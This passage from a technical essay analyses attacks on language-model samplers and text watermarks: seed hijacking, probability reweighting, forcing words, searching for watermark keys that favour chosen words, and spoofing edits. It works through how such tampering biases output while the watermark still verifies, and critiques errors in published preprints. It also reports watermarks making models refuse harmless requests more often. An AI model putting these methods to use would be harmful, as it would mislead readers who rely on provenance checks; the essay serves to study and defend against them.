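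Other engines differ even more from the preprint's description. On CPUs, vLLM gets only a starting value from PyTorch's generator for each draw, and a compiled routine uses it to compute the noise for the whole vocabulary. An adversary who controls only this value can't set the noise for an individual word. They have to try values until one gives the word they want, which is seed selection applied to a single word and takes five tries on average for "positive". *FlashSampling* describes a sampler that never computes the probabilities or their running totals, so an attacker would have to compute the stretches separately before choosing u*.

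### Multiplying the probabilities

Reweighting changes the lengths of the stretches and leaves the random number alone. The adversary chooses a target set and a factor b greater than 1. Before the draw, their code multiplies the probability of every target word by b and then divides all the probabilities by their new sum, so that they add up to 1 again. If the target set had a total probability of p, it now has

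bp / (1 + (b − 1)p).

Suppose "positive" is the only target in the running example. With b = 2, the weights of "stable", "negative" and "positive" are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. With b = 10, the probability of "positive" rises to 0.71.

Both *Blind PRNG Hijacking* and Yao and colleagues let the code intervene at only some steps. At each step, the code reweights the distribution with probability a, the activation chance, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With b = 2 and a = 0.3, the average probability of "positive" is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.24.

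| Factor b | Always active | Active 30% of the time | Active 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no attack) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The activation chance a limits how much the factor b can raise the probability of "positive". At a = 0.3, that probability can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.44 however large b is, so increasing b from 10 to 50 adds only about 6 percentage points.

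The factor b raises a rare word's probability proportionally more than a common word's, because rescaling offsets less of the increase. With b = 10, a word with probability 0.01 rises to 0.092 when the code is active. At a = 0.3, its average probability is 0.035, about three and a half times the original. Yao and colleagues give 1 + a(b − 1) as the upper limit on this amplification, which is 3.7 for these settings. At any single step, the same limit applies to the total probability of the target set, and adding words to the set can't raise it, because the code multiplies every target word's probability by the same factor and divides by the same sum.

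Both preprints also use a threshold, p_min, to keep the attack from favoring implausible words. Yao and colleagues apply it to each word separately. The algorithm in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* checks only whether the most likely target word reaches the threshold. If so, it boosts all the target words, including any below the threshold. Neither preprint gives a value for p_min.

### The same operation as a score bonus

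The softmax turns a score s into a weight of e^s, and b·e^s = e^(s + ln b). Multiplying a word's probability by b before rescaling is therefore the same as adding ln b to its score. A factor of 2 corresponds to a bonus of 0.69 and a factor of 10 to a bonus of 2.30. (These bonuses apply after the code has divided the scores by the temperature T. To get the same effect earlier, the bonus would have to be T·ln b.)

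A green-list watermark works the same way, except that its list changes with the context, while the adversary keeps a fixed list of words chosen for their meaning. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* argues that the attack doesn't disturb the watermark, partly because the attack acts on probabilities and the watermark acts on scores. That distinction makes no mathematical difference, so a target word that is also green receives both bonuses.

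Samplers often already accept such a bonus. *FlashSampling* lists an additive bias, along with temperature and masking, among the ordinary adjustments to the scores before the draw. Reweighting therefore requires a change to the sampler's code or settings, but not predictable randomness. Once "positive" has a 71 percent probability, fair random numbers will select it 71 percent of the time, whether they come from the Mersenne Twister, a cryptographically secure generator or a quantum device.

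*Blind PRNG Hijacking* describes the random stream as the only thing the adversary controls, but its algorithm changes the probabilities before the draw. The algorithm also starts the generator from a fixed seed, 42, though according to the preprint, any other constant would work. Yao and colleagues give a formula that multiplies probabilities, but when discussing defences they say that the attack replaces the seed. Both preprints concede that code for reweighting probabilities could still run on a system with quantum random numbers.

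An adversary who controlled only the random numbers could produce the same bias. To raise "positive" from 0.20 to 0.24, they could place u inside its stretch in 5 percent of cases and leave it alone in the rest, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. "Stable" and "negative" would keep their ratio of 5 to 3, as they do under reweighting. A reader of the finished texts couldn't distinguish the two methods, but the methods leave different traces inside the engine, because reweighting changes the probabilities the sampler uses and this method changes the random numbers.

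### Does alignment training offer any protection?

*Seed Hijacking* concludes that alignment training gives no protection, because it shapes only the distribution. The argument has four premises:

1. Alignment training changes the model's weights, which influence the choice of a word only through the next-token distribution.
2. The adversary acts after the model has computed this distribution.
3. Every token with a positive probability has a stretch on the line, and the adversary can place u inside it.
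4. Training can make an unwanted token unlikely, but the softmax still gives it a positive probability.

If all four hold, training can't stop the adversary from forcing an unwanted token. The weights do act only through the distribution, and the scenario places the adversary after it. But a token with positive probability after the softmax may be removed before the draw, because vLLM applies the temperature, then top-k or top-p truncation, and only then draws. A removed token has a stretch of length zero. In the Gumbel-max version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, truncation sets the token's score to minus infinity, which no finite noise can overcome.

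Suppose training makes the model more cautious about credit ratings, and it now gives "stable" a probability of 0.60, "negative" 0.38 and "positive" 0.02. Without truncation, the adversary can still force "positive" every time. At top-p 0.95, the sampler drops "positive" because "stable" and "negative" already add up to 0.98, so no random number can produce it. The sampler would have kept "positive" at its original probability of 0.20. Training and truncation together can therefore block an adversary who controls only the random numbers.

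How often an adversary can force a payload depends on its text, because every token has to survive truncation at its own step. If each token had a 90 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, a fixed sentence of 20 tokens would get through only 12 percent of the time. But the adversary can look for a wording that survives, and each forced word changes the context, which may make the next one more likely.

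The 720 successful trials don't settle this question, because the researchers excluded targets with negligible probability. They also measured only the forced tokens, so the experiments don't show whether a model that has learned to refuse a request would continue in the forced direction afterwards or correct itself. A separate filter applied to the finished text would still check the forced words.

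Without truncation, very small probabilities do little to stop an adversary who sets the draw. A token with a probability of one in a million covers a range of draw values about eight times as wide as the precision limit, so the adversary can normally force a word that the model would almost never write.

Reweighting is much more sensitive to training. It multiplies the target's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by b. With b = 10, odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, which raises the probability of "positive" from 0.20 to 0.71. After the cautious training, odds of 1 to 49 become 10 to 49, which raises it from 0.02 to only 0.17. A word with a probability of one in a million rises to about one in 100,000. The argument that alignment training gives no protection therefore fails for reweighting with a moderate factor, even without truncation.

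The effect of truncation on reweighting depends on which comes first. In the original example, a sampler with top-p 0.75 drops "positive". If the adversary's code runs after truncation, it multiplies a probability of zero by 10, which changes nothing. If it runs before, "positive" rises to 0.71 and "stable" falls to 0.18. Truncation then keeps only these two words, and rescaling their probabilities raises "positive" to 0.80. The experiments in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* kept the 50 most likely tokens at each step, but the published algorithm doesn't show whether that truncation came before or after the reweighting.

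## When the watermark still verifies

A green-list detector counts green tokens in the finished text, and that count doesn't show whether somebody replaced a random number or changed a probability during generation. Saying that a watermark "survives" such an attack can mean three different things.

- The watermark verifies: its score passes the threshold, for example z > 4.
- Its strength is unchanged: the text scores as high as an honest text of the same length, meaning one generated with the watermark and without an attack.
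- The distribution of the text is unchanged: every word is as likely as it would be in honest text.

A 2,000-token text with a z-score of 23 can lose four fifths of its surplus of green tokens and still verify. Selecting among watermarked reports leaves the watermark about as strong but makes "positive" more likely. Only an unchanged output distribution would rule out biased wording, and watermark detectors don't measure that distribution.

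### Forced words dilute the mark

Suppose a share g of the tokens in an honest text is green, while chance alone would give γ. An adversary now forces a share f of the tokens, choosing them for their meaning and without knowing the green lists. The lists are pseudorandom, so each forced token is green with probability γ, as in text without a watermark. The expected green share becomes

(1 − f)g + fγ = γ + (1 − f)(g − γ).

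The surplus over chance shrinks by the factor 1 − f. The length of the text and γ stay the same, so the expected z-score shrinks by the same factor:

z after = (1 − f) × z before.

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* reports a z-score of 22.99 for honest watermarked texts of 2,000 tokens. Forcing 100 of those tokens (5 percent) lowers the score to about 21.8, and an adversary would have to force 83 percent to lower it to 4. Shorter texts start with a lower score, so forcing a smaller share of their tokens brings them to 4. The 200-token texts of Kirchenbauer and colleagues average 159.5 green tokens, which corresponds to a z-score of 8.4, and forcing 52 percent of the tokens lowers that to 4. In a credit report of that length, forcing the single word "positive" lowers the score by 0.04.

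The rule assumes that the forced positions are typical. In practice an adversary would force a word where it fits, which is where the model is uncertain, and those positions contribute most of the green surplus. If half the tokens are nearly certain and the other half contribute the whole surplus, forcing 5 percent of the text, all of it in the uncertain half, removes 10 percent of the surplus, and 22.99 falls to 20.7.

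It also assumes that the lists change from one context to the next, but Unigram uses a single list throughout. With γ = 0.5, making "positive" 5 percent of the text would raise a Unigram z-score from 22.99 to 24.1 if the word is green, or lower it to 19.6 if the word is red.

Forcing a word during generation damages the watermark less than editing it in later. The watermarking code includes the forced word when it computes the next green list, so the next token carries the mark as usual. An edit after generation also changes the lists the detector computes for the tokens that follow, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. If each list depends on one preceding token, an isolated edit disrupts the mark on two tokens instead of one, and editing 5 percent of the words lowers the z-score by about 10 percent.

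Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, use the same kind of mixture to describe edited text, in which some tokens carry the mark and the rest behave as they would by chance. For their watermark, and for text that stays about equally uncertain throughout, the marked share can shrink as texts get longer, and adding up the token scores still detects the mark as long as the number of marked tokens grows faster than the square root of the length. The dilution rule gives the same threshold for green lists. An honest z-score grows with the square root of the length, so forcing a constant share of the tokens can't hide the mark in a long enough text.

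### Overriding a Gumbel-max watermark

The same rule applies to the Gumbel-max watermark, whose score is the sum of −ln(1 − R). This score averages 1 per token in unmarked text. Tokens that the watermark picks average 1.78 in the running example, and less in ordinary text because many of its tokens are predictable.

Sander and colleagues show that the total score of n unmarked tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean n, which has a standard deviation of √n. Suppose a watermarked text of 400 tokens averages 1.3 per token. Its total score is 120 above the unmarked mean, or 6 standard deviations. Forcing 5 percent of the tokens regardless of their keyed numbers lowers the average score of those tokens to 1. The total is then 114 above the unmarked mean, or 5.7 standard deviations, so the watermark still verifies easily.

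If a watermark derives the sampler's random numbers from a key, replacing all of them erases the watermark, because the token scores under the real key then average 1, as they would for unwatermarked text. A green-list watermark keeps its z-score even if an adversary replaces all of the sampler's random numbers, as long as the new numbers are just as random as the old ones.

An adversary can bias TextSeal's output by controlling only the random switch between its two keys. The adversary compares the two tokens that the keys would produce and picks the preferred one. In the running example, this raises the probability of "positive" from 20 to 36 percent. The detector's combined score doesn't fall, because each token is still one that one of the keys would produce.

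### Reweighting keeps more of the mark

The dilution rule applies to forced words. Reweighting and the green-list bonus both multiply probabilities, so their order doesn't matter. A blind attack, which ignores the green lists, therefore produces exactly the text that an untampered watermark would produce on a model that already favoured the target words.

A blind attack usually leaves a strong watermark because target words get the green bonus like any other word, so those that reach the text are green more often than chance. The z-score depends on how much uncertainty the attack leaves about the next word. A factor that evens out the probabilities gives the green bonus more influence over which word is chosen, while one that makes a single word nearly certain gives it less.

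An aware attack multiplies a target word only when it is green. If green words have a total probability G before the attack and green target words account for q of it, the probability of a green token becomes

(G + (b − 1)q) / (1 + (b − 1)q).

This is never lower than G, because the attack can turn red tokens into green ones but never the reverse. It is higher than G whenever q is positive and some red tokens were possible.

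The table shows this calculation for the credit report with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The values are averages over the eight possible ways to colour three words, assuming that the attack is active at every step.

| Intervention | Probability of "positive" | Share of green tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 0.23 | 0.760 |
| Blind reweighting, b = 2 | 0.34 | 0.768 |
| Blind reweighting, b = 10 | 0.63 | 0.717 |
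| Aware reweighting, b = 10 | 0.46 | 0.814 |
| "Positive" forced every time | 1.00 | 0.500 |

Blind reweighting with b = 2 makes the three words closer to equally likely and slightly strengthens the watermark. With b = 10, "positive" dominates and the green surplus falls by 17 percent. The aware attack strengthens the watermark, but it produces "positive" less often than the blind attack with the same factor, because it boosts the word only when the word is green.

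### The orthogonality argument

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* explains the survival of the watermark differently, by a property it calls green-list orthogonality. The argument has five steps:

1. The key and the context determine each green list. To anyone without the key, the list looks like a random share γ of the vocabulary.
2. The adversary chooses the target words for their meaning, without using the key.
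3. On average, a share γ of the target words is therefore green.
4. When the attack steers the text towards target words, the share of green tokens stays at γ, "the same as under honest watermarked generation".
5. The attack therefore preserves the z-score and leaves no trace in other statistics of the text.

The first three steps hold for green lists that change with the context, but the fourth contains the mistake. Honest watermarked text has a green share above γ, and the z-score measures that excess. If the green share really were γ, the expected z-score would be zero and the watermark would be gone. The conclusion that the watermark survives is still roughly right for moderate attacks because, as explained above, forcing a few words removes only a small part of the excess, and under reweighting, target words also receive the green bonus.

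The size of any error in the argument depends on the target set's share of the probability. The preprint instead calls the error tiny because the set is a small part of the vocabulary. Twenty words are 0.06 percent of a 32,000-token vocabulary, but they can make up most of a text if the attack keeps choosing them.

The independence of the lists doesn't fully support the fifth step. Independence concerns which words are green, but the attack changes how often particular words appear, and a test can count words without knowing the green lists. The second step also doesn't hold for the aware attack, which uses the key to decide which target words to boost.

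The researchers tested the property by running a blind attack at five watermark strengths, with δ from 0.5 to 8. They found a correlation of 0.577 between δ and the target rate, which was not statistically significant, and took the lack of significance as confirmation of the property. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

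The same runs more directly test the claim that the attack doesn't change the z-score. If that were true, the ratio of attacked to honest scores would be close to 1 at every watermark strength. From the weakest watermark to the strongest, the ratios were 3.14, 3.39, 1.22, 1.27 and 1.01.

### The reported scores

The main experiments used the general-purpose Qwen2-7B-Instruct and two medical models, BioMistral-7B and a Llama-3-8B model trained further on medical text. Each model generated 2,000 tokens for each of three financial prompts, about markets, equities and cryptocurrencies. The researchers tested the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues on all three models, and Unigram and DiPmark only on Qwen2.

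| Watermark and model | Blind z-score | Aware z-score | Blind target rate | Aware target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, Qwen2 | 26.29 | 55.61 | 0.587 | 0.615 |
| Green list, Llama-3 medical | 40.37 | 42.42 | 0.657 | 0.440 |
| Green list, BioMistral | 51.65 | 70.02 | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| Unigram, Qwen2 | 66.12 | 71.69 | 0.868 | 0.811 |
| DiPmark, Qwen2 | 23.26 | 40.16 | 0.595 | 0.533 |

In the main result, the aware attack on Qwen2 with the green list raised the z-score from 22.99 to 55.61, a factor of 2.42. Target words made up 22.1% of the tokens in clean text and 61.5% under the attack.

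Five of the ten scores in the table are higher than the stated settings allow, assuming Unigram uses the same γ = 0.5 that the preprint gives. If all 2,000 tokens were green, the green count would exceed its expected value by 1,000. The standard deviation is 22.4, so the highest possible score is 44.7.

The part of the preprint about its defence also reports a green share of 0.789 for the score of 55.61 and a green share of 0.460 for a score of 21.65. Solving for γ and the text length from these two pairs gives γ = 0.25 and 2,000 tokens. With γ = 0.5, a green share of 0.460 would be below chance and the z-score would be negative. Treating the three texts as one of 6,000 tokens, still with γ = 0.5, would raise the limit to 77.5, but a green share of 0.789 would then give a score of only 44.8.

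The experiments therefore almost certainly used γ = 0.25, for which every score in the table is possible. Yao and colleagues make a similar slip, giving 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another. With γ = 0.25, the honest baseline of 22.99 means 47 percent of the tokens were green, and the aware attack raised this to 79 percent.

A larger problem with the comparisons is that the preprint divides every score by 22.99, the honest score for Qwen2 with the green list, even when the attack ran on another model or watermark. It describes Unigram's blind score of 66.12 as 2.87 times Unigram's own baseline, but that ratio also uses 22.99. The preprint gives no honest scores for Unigram, DiPmark or the two medical models, so Unigram's actual baseline on such texts could be 30 or 60. Only the first row of the table, which is based on three prompts, supports any statement about amplification.

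### What the settings allow

According to the notes to the preprint's table, the attack used b = 10 and was active at 30 percent of the steps. If the other steps kept the honest green share of 47 percent, making every token at the active steps green would raise the overall share to only 63 percent and the z-score to only 39. Even with all those tokens green, a z-score of 55.61 would require a green share of 70 percent at the other steps, close to the 71 percent maximum that the bonus can produce.

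The preprint's reported target rate of 0.615 is also too high. If the untouched steps keep their natural rate of 0.221, the overall rate can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.221 = 0.455. Each word becomes context for the next, so the text could drift towards more target words as it goes on, but the drift would have to be large to explain the difference.

A different passage attributes the same table to stronger settings, with b = 50 and the attack active at 70 percent of the steps. Both figures are possible under those settings. The passage also gives a z-score of 25.55 for an aware attack at the weaker settings, which is 16 percent above the honest score of 22.03, not 142 percent. The factor of 2.42 probably belongs to the stronger attack, but another section assigns the blind score of 26.29 to the weaker one, so the preprint leaves this unclear.

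Repetition probably inflated some of the scores. A blind attack is equivalent to honest watermarking of a tilted model, so when contexts vary, the bonus caps its average green share. For γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, this cap corresponds to a z-score of 47.6, but the blind attack on BioMistral scored 51.65. In the runs with δ = 1, the cap is 23.3 and the blind attack scored 29.08. Repeated phrases could explain the excess because they break the detector's assumption that tokens are independent. About a quarter of the four-token sequences in the attacked Qwen2 texts were repeats.

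The scores at different lengths support the same conclusion. Under the aware attack, the z-score was 17.26 at 500 tokens, 30.46 at 1,000 and 55.61 at 2,000. It grew faster than the factor of 1.41 per doubling that a constant green share would produce. The fixed seed suggests that the shorter texts are the openings of the longer ones. If so, 67 percent of the first thousand tokens were green, and 91 percent of the second thousand.

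### Does a blind attack destroy the watermark?

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* reports two incompatible results for the blind attack on Qwen2. Its tables give the score of 26.29 cited above, which is 1.143 times the honest score. Its text about the detector tests gives a ratio of 0.125 for a blind attack at the weaker settings. That would be a z-score of about 2.8, which is too low to verify. The preprint attributes this low score to the attacker's ignorance of the watermark.

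An attack that merely ignores the watermark can't lower the z-score this much. If the attack is active at 30 percent of the steps and the words it forces there are green only as often as chance predicts, the dilution rule implies that 70 percent of the z-score remains. Even if every token at those steps were red, about 36 percent would remain. A ratio of 0.125 looks more like a text that carried no watermark for most of its length.

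Yao and colleagues report a more extreme result. In their credit assessments, honest watermarked texts averaged a z-score of 6.22, texts under an aware attack 6.77, and texts under a blind attack 0.00. They conclude that the blind attack destroys the watermark, but it raised the share of target words only from 0.012 to 0.032. Forcing an additional 2 percent of the tokens should lower the z-score only from 6.22 to about 6.1.

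The investment texts show the same pattern, with 7.85 for honest text and 0.00 under a blind attack. The two sets of clean texts, which had no watermark, also averaged exactly 0.00. An average over 50 unwatermarked texts would normally differ from zero by about 0.1, so four averages of 0.00 are very unlikely to be measurements. Missing scores entered as zeros would explain them, and the blind attack may have run with the watermark switched off, since the published algorithm treats it as optional. These results don't show that a blind attack removes a watermark, and by the arithmetic a mild attack can't remove one.

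### Changing the meaning after generation

Researchers knew before 2026 that editing a watermarked text can change its meaning without removing the watermark. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call piggyback spoofing, in which someone alters a few words of a genuinely watermarked text and presents the result as the model's own. In their example, an edited short biography of Alan Turing gives his birth year as 1950 instead of 1912 and calls him American, yet its watermark z-score remains 5.98.

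For a larger test, they had GPT-4 change one or two words in each text to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. With the green-list watermark, 94.17 percent of the altered texts still scored above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning. In a separate test on three watermarks, they inserted unrelated offensive words at random positions. The median text still verified after insertions totaling more than 20 percent of its length.

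The dilution rule predicts a similar figure. Each inserted word is unmarked, changes the list used to check the next word, and makes the text longer. Inserting new words equal to a share x of the original length multiplies the z-score by about (1 − x)/√(1 + x). A text with a z-score of 5.98 falls to the threshold of 4 at x = 0.25.

The robustness that lets a watermark survive a paraphrase also allows spoofing, because the watermark still verifies after someone changes a date in the text. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark alone can't prove that a text is authentic, and they suggest combining it with a signature.

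A provider that keeps a log can show that it never produced the spoofed biography. It can't do the same for a report biased through a sampling attack, because its own system produced that text and the log will match it.

### Watermarks that depend on the content

Since 2025, watermark designers have proposed several ways to tie the mark more closely to the text's content. Cocktail, a scheme by Feng and colleagues, embeds two signals in every token, each with its own key. The robust signal depends on one preceding token and survives most edits. The fragile signal depends on the whole text so far, so a single change disrupts it from that point on. If only the robust signal passes its threshold, the detector labels the text as tampered with.

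In tests with two models, a watermark with an added fragile signal flagged 89.5 to 100 percent of the altered texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the intact ones. The best watermark with a single signal flagged 23.1 percent of the altered texts. The fragile signal gives little protection against changes at the end of a text, because few tokens follow them. For example, a changed outlook would be hard to detect if it were the last word of a report.

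Cocktail would detect a change from "stable" to "positive" near the beginning of a published credit report, but not a sampler that forced "positive" during generation. The watermarking code computes all later signals from text that includes the forced word, and the detector reads the same text. Forcing 5 percent of the tokens lowers both scores by about 5 percent, and the text normally still counts as intact.

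Digital signatures are stricter, because they fail after any change to the signed text. In a scheme from *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), the system signs each block of the response and hides the signature in the next block. This strictness caused problems when Feng and colleagues ran Bileve, an earlier watermark with a signature. Its check failed on 91.1 percent of unmodified texts, because converting the text back into tokens sometimes gave different tokens from those the model had generated.

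Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, allow for small changes to the text. They call a watermark unforgeable if no feasible attacker can produce a text that verifies but is far from every response the attacker received from the watermarked model. Their scheme tolerates substituted symbols, and its detector can recover a passage of the original response, so a reader could see that an altered report had originally said "stable".

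The definition compares text with the model's own responses, so it covers forgeries by outsiders. A report biased by a compromised sampler is one of those responses. It verifies, and recovery returns the biased wording.

*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that might offer partial protection. A language model writes an unwatermarked draft. A second model turns the meaning of the whole draft into a list of "green" words, and the language model then paraphrases the draft with a bonus for those words. The detector computes the list from the text it receives. The researchers trained the second model to give similar lists for paraphrases and very different lists when the sentiment changes.

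The researchers measured detection by the chance that a watermarked text scores higher than an unwatermarked one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. On news-like texts, this was 98 percent for their method and 100 percent for an ordinary green-list watermark. Reversing the sentiment lowered it to 35 percent for their method, so their watermark no longer verified on the altered text, but only to 99 percent for the green list.

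If the sampler is compromised, whether the watermark verifies would depend on when the attack takes place. If the adversary biases the draft, the green list is based on the biased meaning, so the final text verifies. The score should fall if the adversary reverses the meaning only during the paraphrase, because the detector then computes a different green list from the one used in generation. Liu and colleagues tested only changes to finished texts.

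## Choosing the watermark key to favour certain words

Whoever chooses the watermark key can use the watermark itself to bias the output. In the running example with δ = 2, "positive" has a probability of 0.65 if it alone is green and 0.03 if it alone is red. The two cases differ only in the key, with the same model, prompt and random stream.

These extremes require every rival word to have the opposite colour. If the other 0.80 of the probability is instead spread over many words, half of it on green ones, "positive" gets 0.31 when green and 0.06 when red, so the key still changes its probability fivefold.

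### Searching for a key

Unigram is the easiest target because its green list never changes. Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and an adversary wants five favourable words to be green and five unfavourable ones to be red. Each word has the right colour under half of all keys, so all ten do under about one key in 2^10, or 1,024. The adversary can search for such a key without running the language model, by computing the green list for one key after another until all ten words have the right colour.

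| Keys tried | Chance of finding all ten colours right |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Each additional word doubles the average number of keys an adversary must try, so 20 words take about a million. An adversary who tolerates a few mistakes needs far fewer, because about one key in 170 gives at least 16 of the 20 words their intended colours. The number also depends on the share γ. With γ = 0.25, about one key in 4,300 makes five chosen words green and another five red.

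Where half of the remaining probability belongs to green words, a rare green word appears 1.76 times as often as without the watermark, and a rare red word 0.24 times as often. Favourable words therefore become about seven times as likely relative to unfavourable ones wherever the model is undecided. The watermark stays equally strong because the detector counts the same words as green.

Nothing about the chosen key looks unusual. One in 1,024 honestly chosen keys would colour the ten words the same way by chance, and one in 18 would match on at least eight. An investigator who looks for a suspicious group of words after obtaining the key will probably find one. The colouring is strong evidence only if the investigator wrote down the ten words before seeing the key.

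### Lists that change with the context

Searching for a favourable key helps much less when the green list depends on the preceding token. Suppose "positive" follows 100 different words equally often. With a randomly chosen key and γ = 0.5, it is green after about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5. With the best of 1,000 keys, it is green after about 66. If the other two words keep random colours, this raises the average probability of "positive" in the running example from 0.23 to 0.27. Searching a million keys raises it to about 0.30.

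Adding target words weakens the effect further. Ten target words and 100 possible preceding words form 1,000 pairs, each assigned a colour, and the best of 1,000 keys gives the desired colour to only about 55 percent of them.

Stock phrases are the exception. If every credit report contains the sentence "The outlook for the issuer is ...", the word for the outlook always follows "is", so a scheme that hashes one preceding token uses the same green list each time. One key in eight makes "positive" green and the other two words red, which gives "positive" its probability of 0.65 in every report. Hashing more preceding tokens doesn't help if they all belong to the stock phrase. An adversary can also look for a key that makes a chosen word green after each of ten stock phrases, which again means trying about 1,024 keys.

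Keys of this kind are coming into wide use. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will carry a version of SynthID-Text, and about 190 organisations have signed the European code of practice on marking AI-generated content. In Anthropic's scheme, the key and a few preceding words determine each word choice, so the model might write "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next. The key therefore cannot favour the same words everywhere. But when a phrase recurs word for word, the key should produce the same values each time.

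Anthropic compares the watermark to a board game in which the players read their rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit. The random start makes the game fair. A player who could choose the starting digit would look for a stretch with the rolls they wanted. Anthropic doesn't explain in the article how it generated its key or how long it will keep using it.

### The average over keys and the key in use

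A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys, but this doesn't limit how far the probabilities under any one key can differ from the model's. The table shows how the probability of "positive" in a single context depends on the key. The second row uses the simple keyed-order rule introduced with DiPmark.

| Watermark | Least favourable key | Most favourable key | Average over keys |
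|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Keyed order | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Averaged over keys, the two distortion-free schemes match the model's original probabilities. Yet of the three schemes, the Gumbel-max watermark is the one whose output depends most on the choice of key. In this example, one key in five makes it output "positive" every time.

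The same key also affects other issuers whose reports use the same phrase. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the keyed numbers were 0.35 for "stable" and 0.70 for "negative", so "negative" is chosen over "stable" whenever the model gives it more than about a third of the probability of "stable". Issuers with a fairly safe outlook will therefore receive "negative" as long as the provider keeps this key.

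In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between preserving a model's probabilities for one token, for one whole text, and for many texts taken together. They find that existing distortion-free schemes preserve the probabilities for one text but not across many, because the same combination of secret key and context eventually recurs. They also prove that no detectable watermark can preserve the probabilities across many texts when these combinations recur.

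Using a new secret key for every text would avoid the problem, but the detector would have to try every key. If one key wrongly flags a text with probability p, at least one of M keys does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. At the usual threshold of z = 4, where p is about 3 in 100,000, a thousand keys would wrongly flag 3 percent of unwatermarked texts, and 100,000 keys would flag about 95 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must stay finite.

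A detector can check a text against a thousand keys with the same error rate as for a single key if its z-score threshold is raised to about 5.4. A typical 200-token text from the original green-list experiments, with a z-score of 8.4, would still pass. Switching among a thousand honestly generated keys would average out most of any one key's chance bias towards particular words. It wouldn't stop an adversary who generates the keys, since finding a thousand Unigram keys that favour ten chosen words takes only about a million trials.

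### How much one honest key matters

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) calculates how far a single reused key can deviate from the average. Its watermark uses a keyed hash to label each complete text, rather than each token, green or red, and the system slightly favours green texts. An analyst can then estimate what share of a large pool of texts is watermarked, while no single text exposes its writer.

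Let π₀ be the share of texts that the hash is designed to colour green. Averaged over random keys, the model's unwatermarked answers to a prompt are green with probability π₀. From one key to another, this probability varies with a variance of

π₀(1 − π₀) × (the chance that two independent answers are identical).

Suppose the whole text is the one-word outlook. Two answers then match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With π₀ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the split across keys is √(0.25 × 0.38) = 0.31, so a typical key produces a split far from even. Collecting 10,000 answers reduces the sampling noise to 0.005 but does not change the key's deviation. With long essays, two answers are almost never identical, so the choice of key hardly matters.

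A key's deviations also cancel out over a varied set of prompts. Han and Hashimoto describe a further bias that survives such variety, but it comes from the watermark's design. When a prompt has few possible answers, the watermark can't favour green ones as much as intended, so on average over keys the analyst underestimates the watermarked share. Their fixed-key result therefore supports the claim that a particular key's slant lasts where the same short answers keep recurring, as in credit ratings, but not that every key has a lasting slant.

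In their experiments with pools of 2,000 web texts, the estimated share of watermarked texts had an average bias of 0.0038 or less. This bias has nothing to do with the opinions in the texts. The researchers also averaged over 20 random keys, which hides the result for the worst key. More importantly, their analysis assumes that the key is independent of the texts, and an adversary who searches for a key breaks this assumption.

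One of their guarantees does hold for every key, including a chosen one. No key can make a text more than e^ε times as likely as the model would, where the provider sets ε. At ε = 1 this factor is 2.7, so no key could raise the probability of "positive" above 0.54. The same limit leaves a single text with too little signal for anyone to verify its watermark.

### Shifts that nobody intended

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, measured how an ordinary watermark changes a model's behaviour. They tested the green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and on several others. Truthfulness fell in all four, and it fell more with the green list than with Gumbel-max.

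Phi-3-Mini refused harmless requests more often, by 14.2 percent under the green-list watermark and 43.5 percent under Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B refused them less often, by 7.0 and 9.1 percent respectively, and gave slightly more unsafe answers.

Verma and colleagues attribute the shifts to the red and green lists being chosen without regard to meaning. A word needed for a refusal, such as "authorities", may be red while "explosive" is green. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* uses this independence from meaning to argue that an attack does not affect the watermark. The same independence means that a particular key can happen to disfavour the words needed for a careful answer.

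The large Gumbel-max shift is more surprising, because averaged over keys this watermark shouldn't change how often a model refuses. Using a single key could explain it. For the first word of an answer, the code may use only the fixed marker that opens the model's turn as the preceding tokens. The first word would then get the same keyed numbers for every prompt. Many refusals are recognisable from their first word, so one key could shift the refusal rate across prompts. This is a conjecture, because Verma and colleagues report no comparison of keys. They also don't study fairness or bias, so they provide no evidence about political slant.

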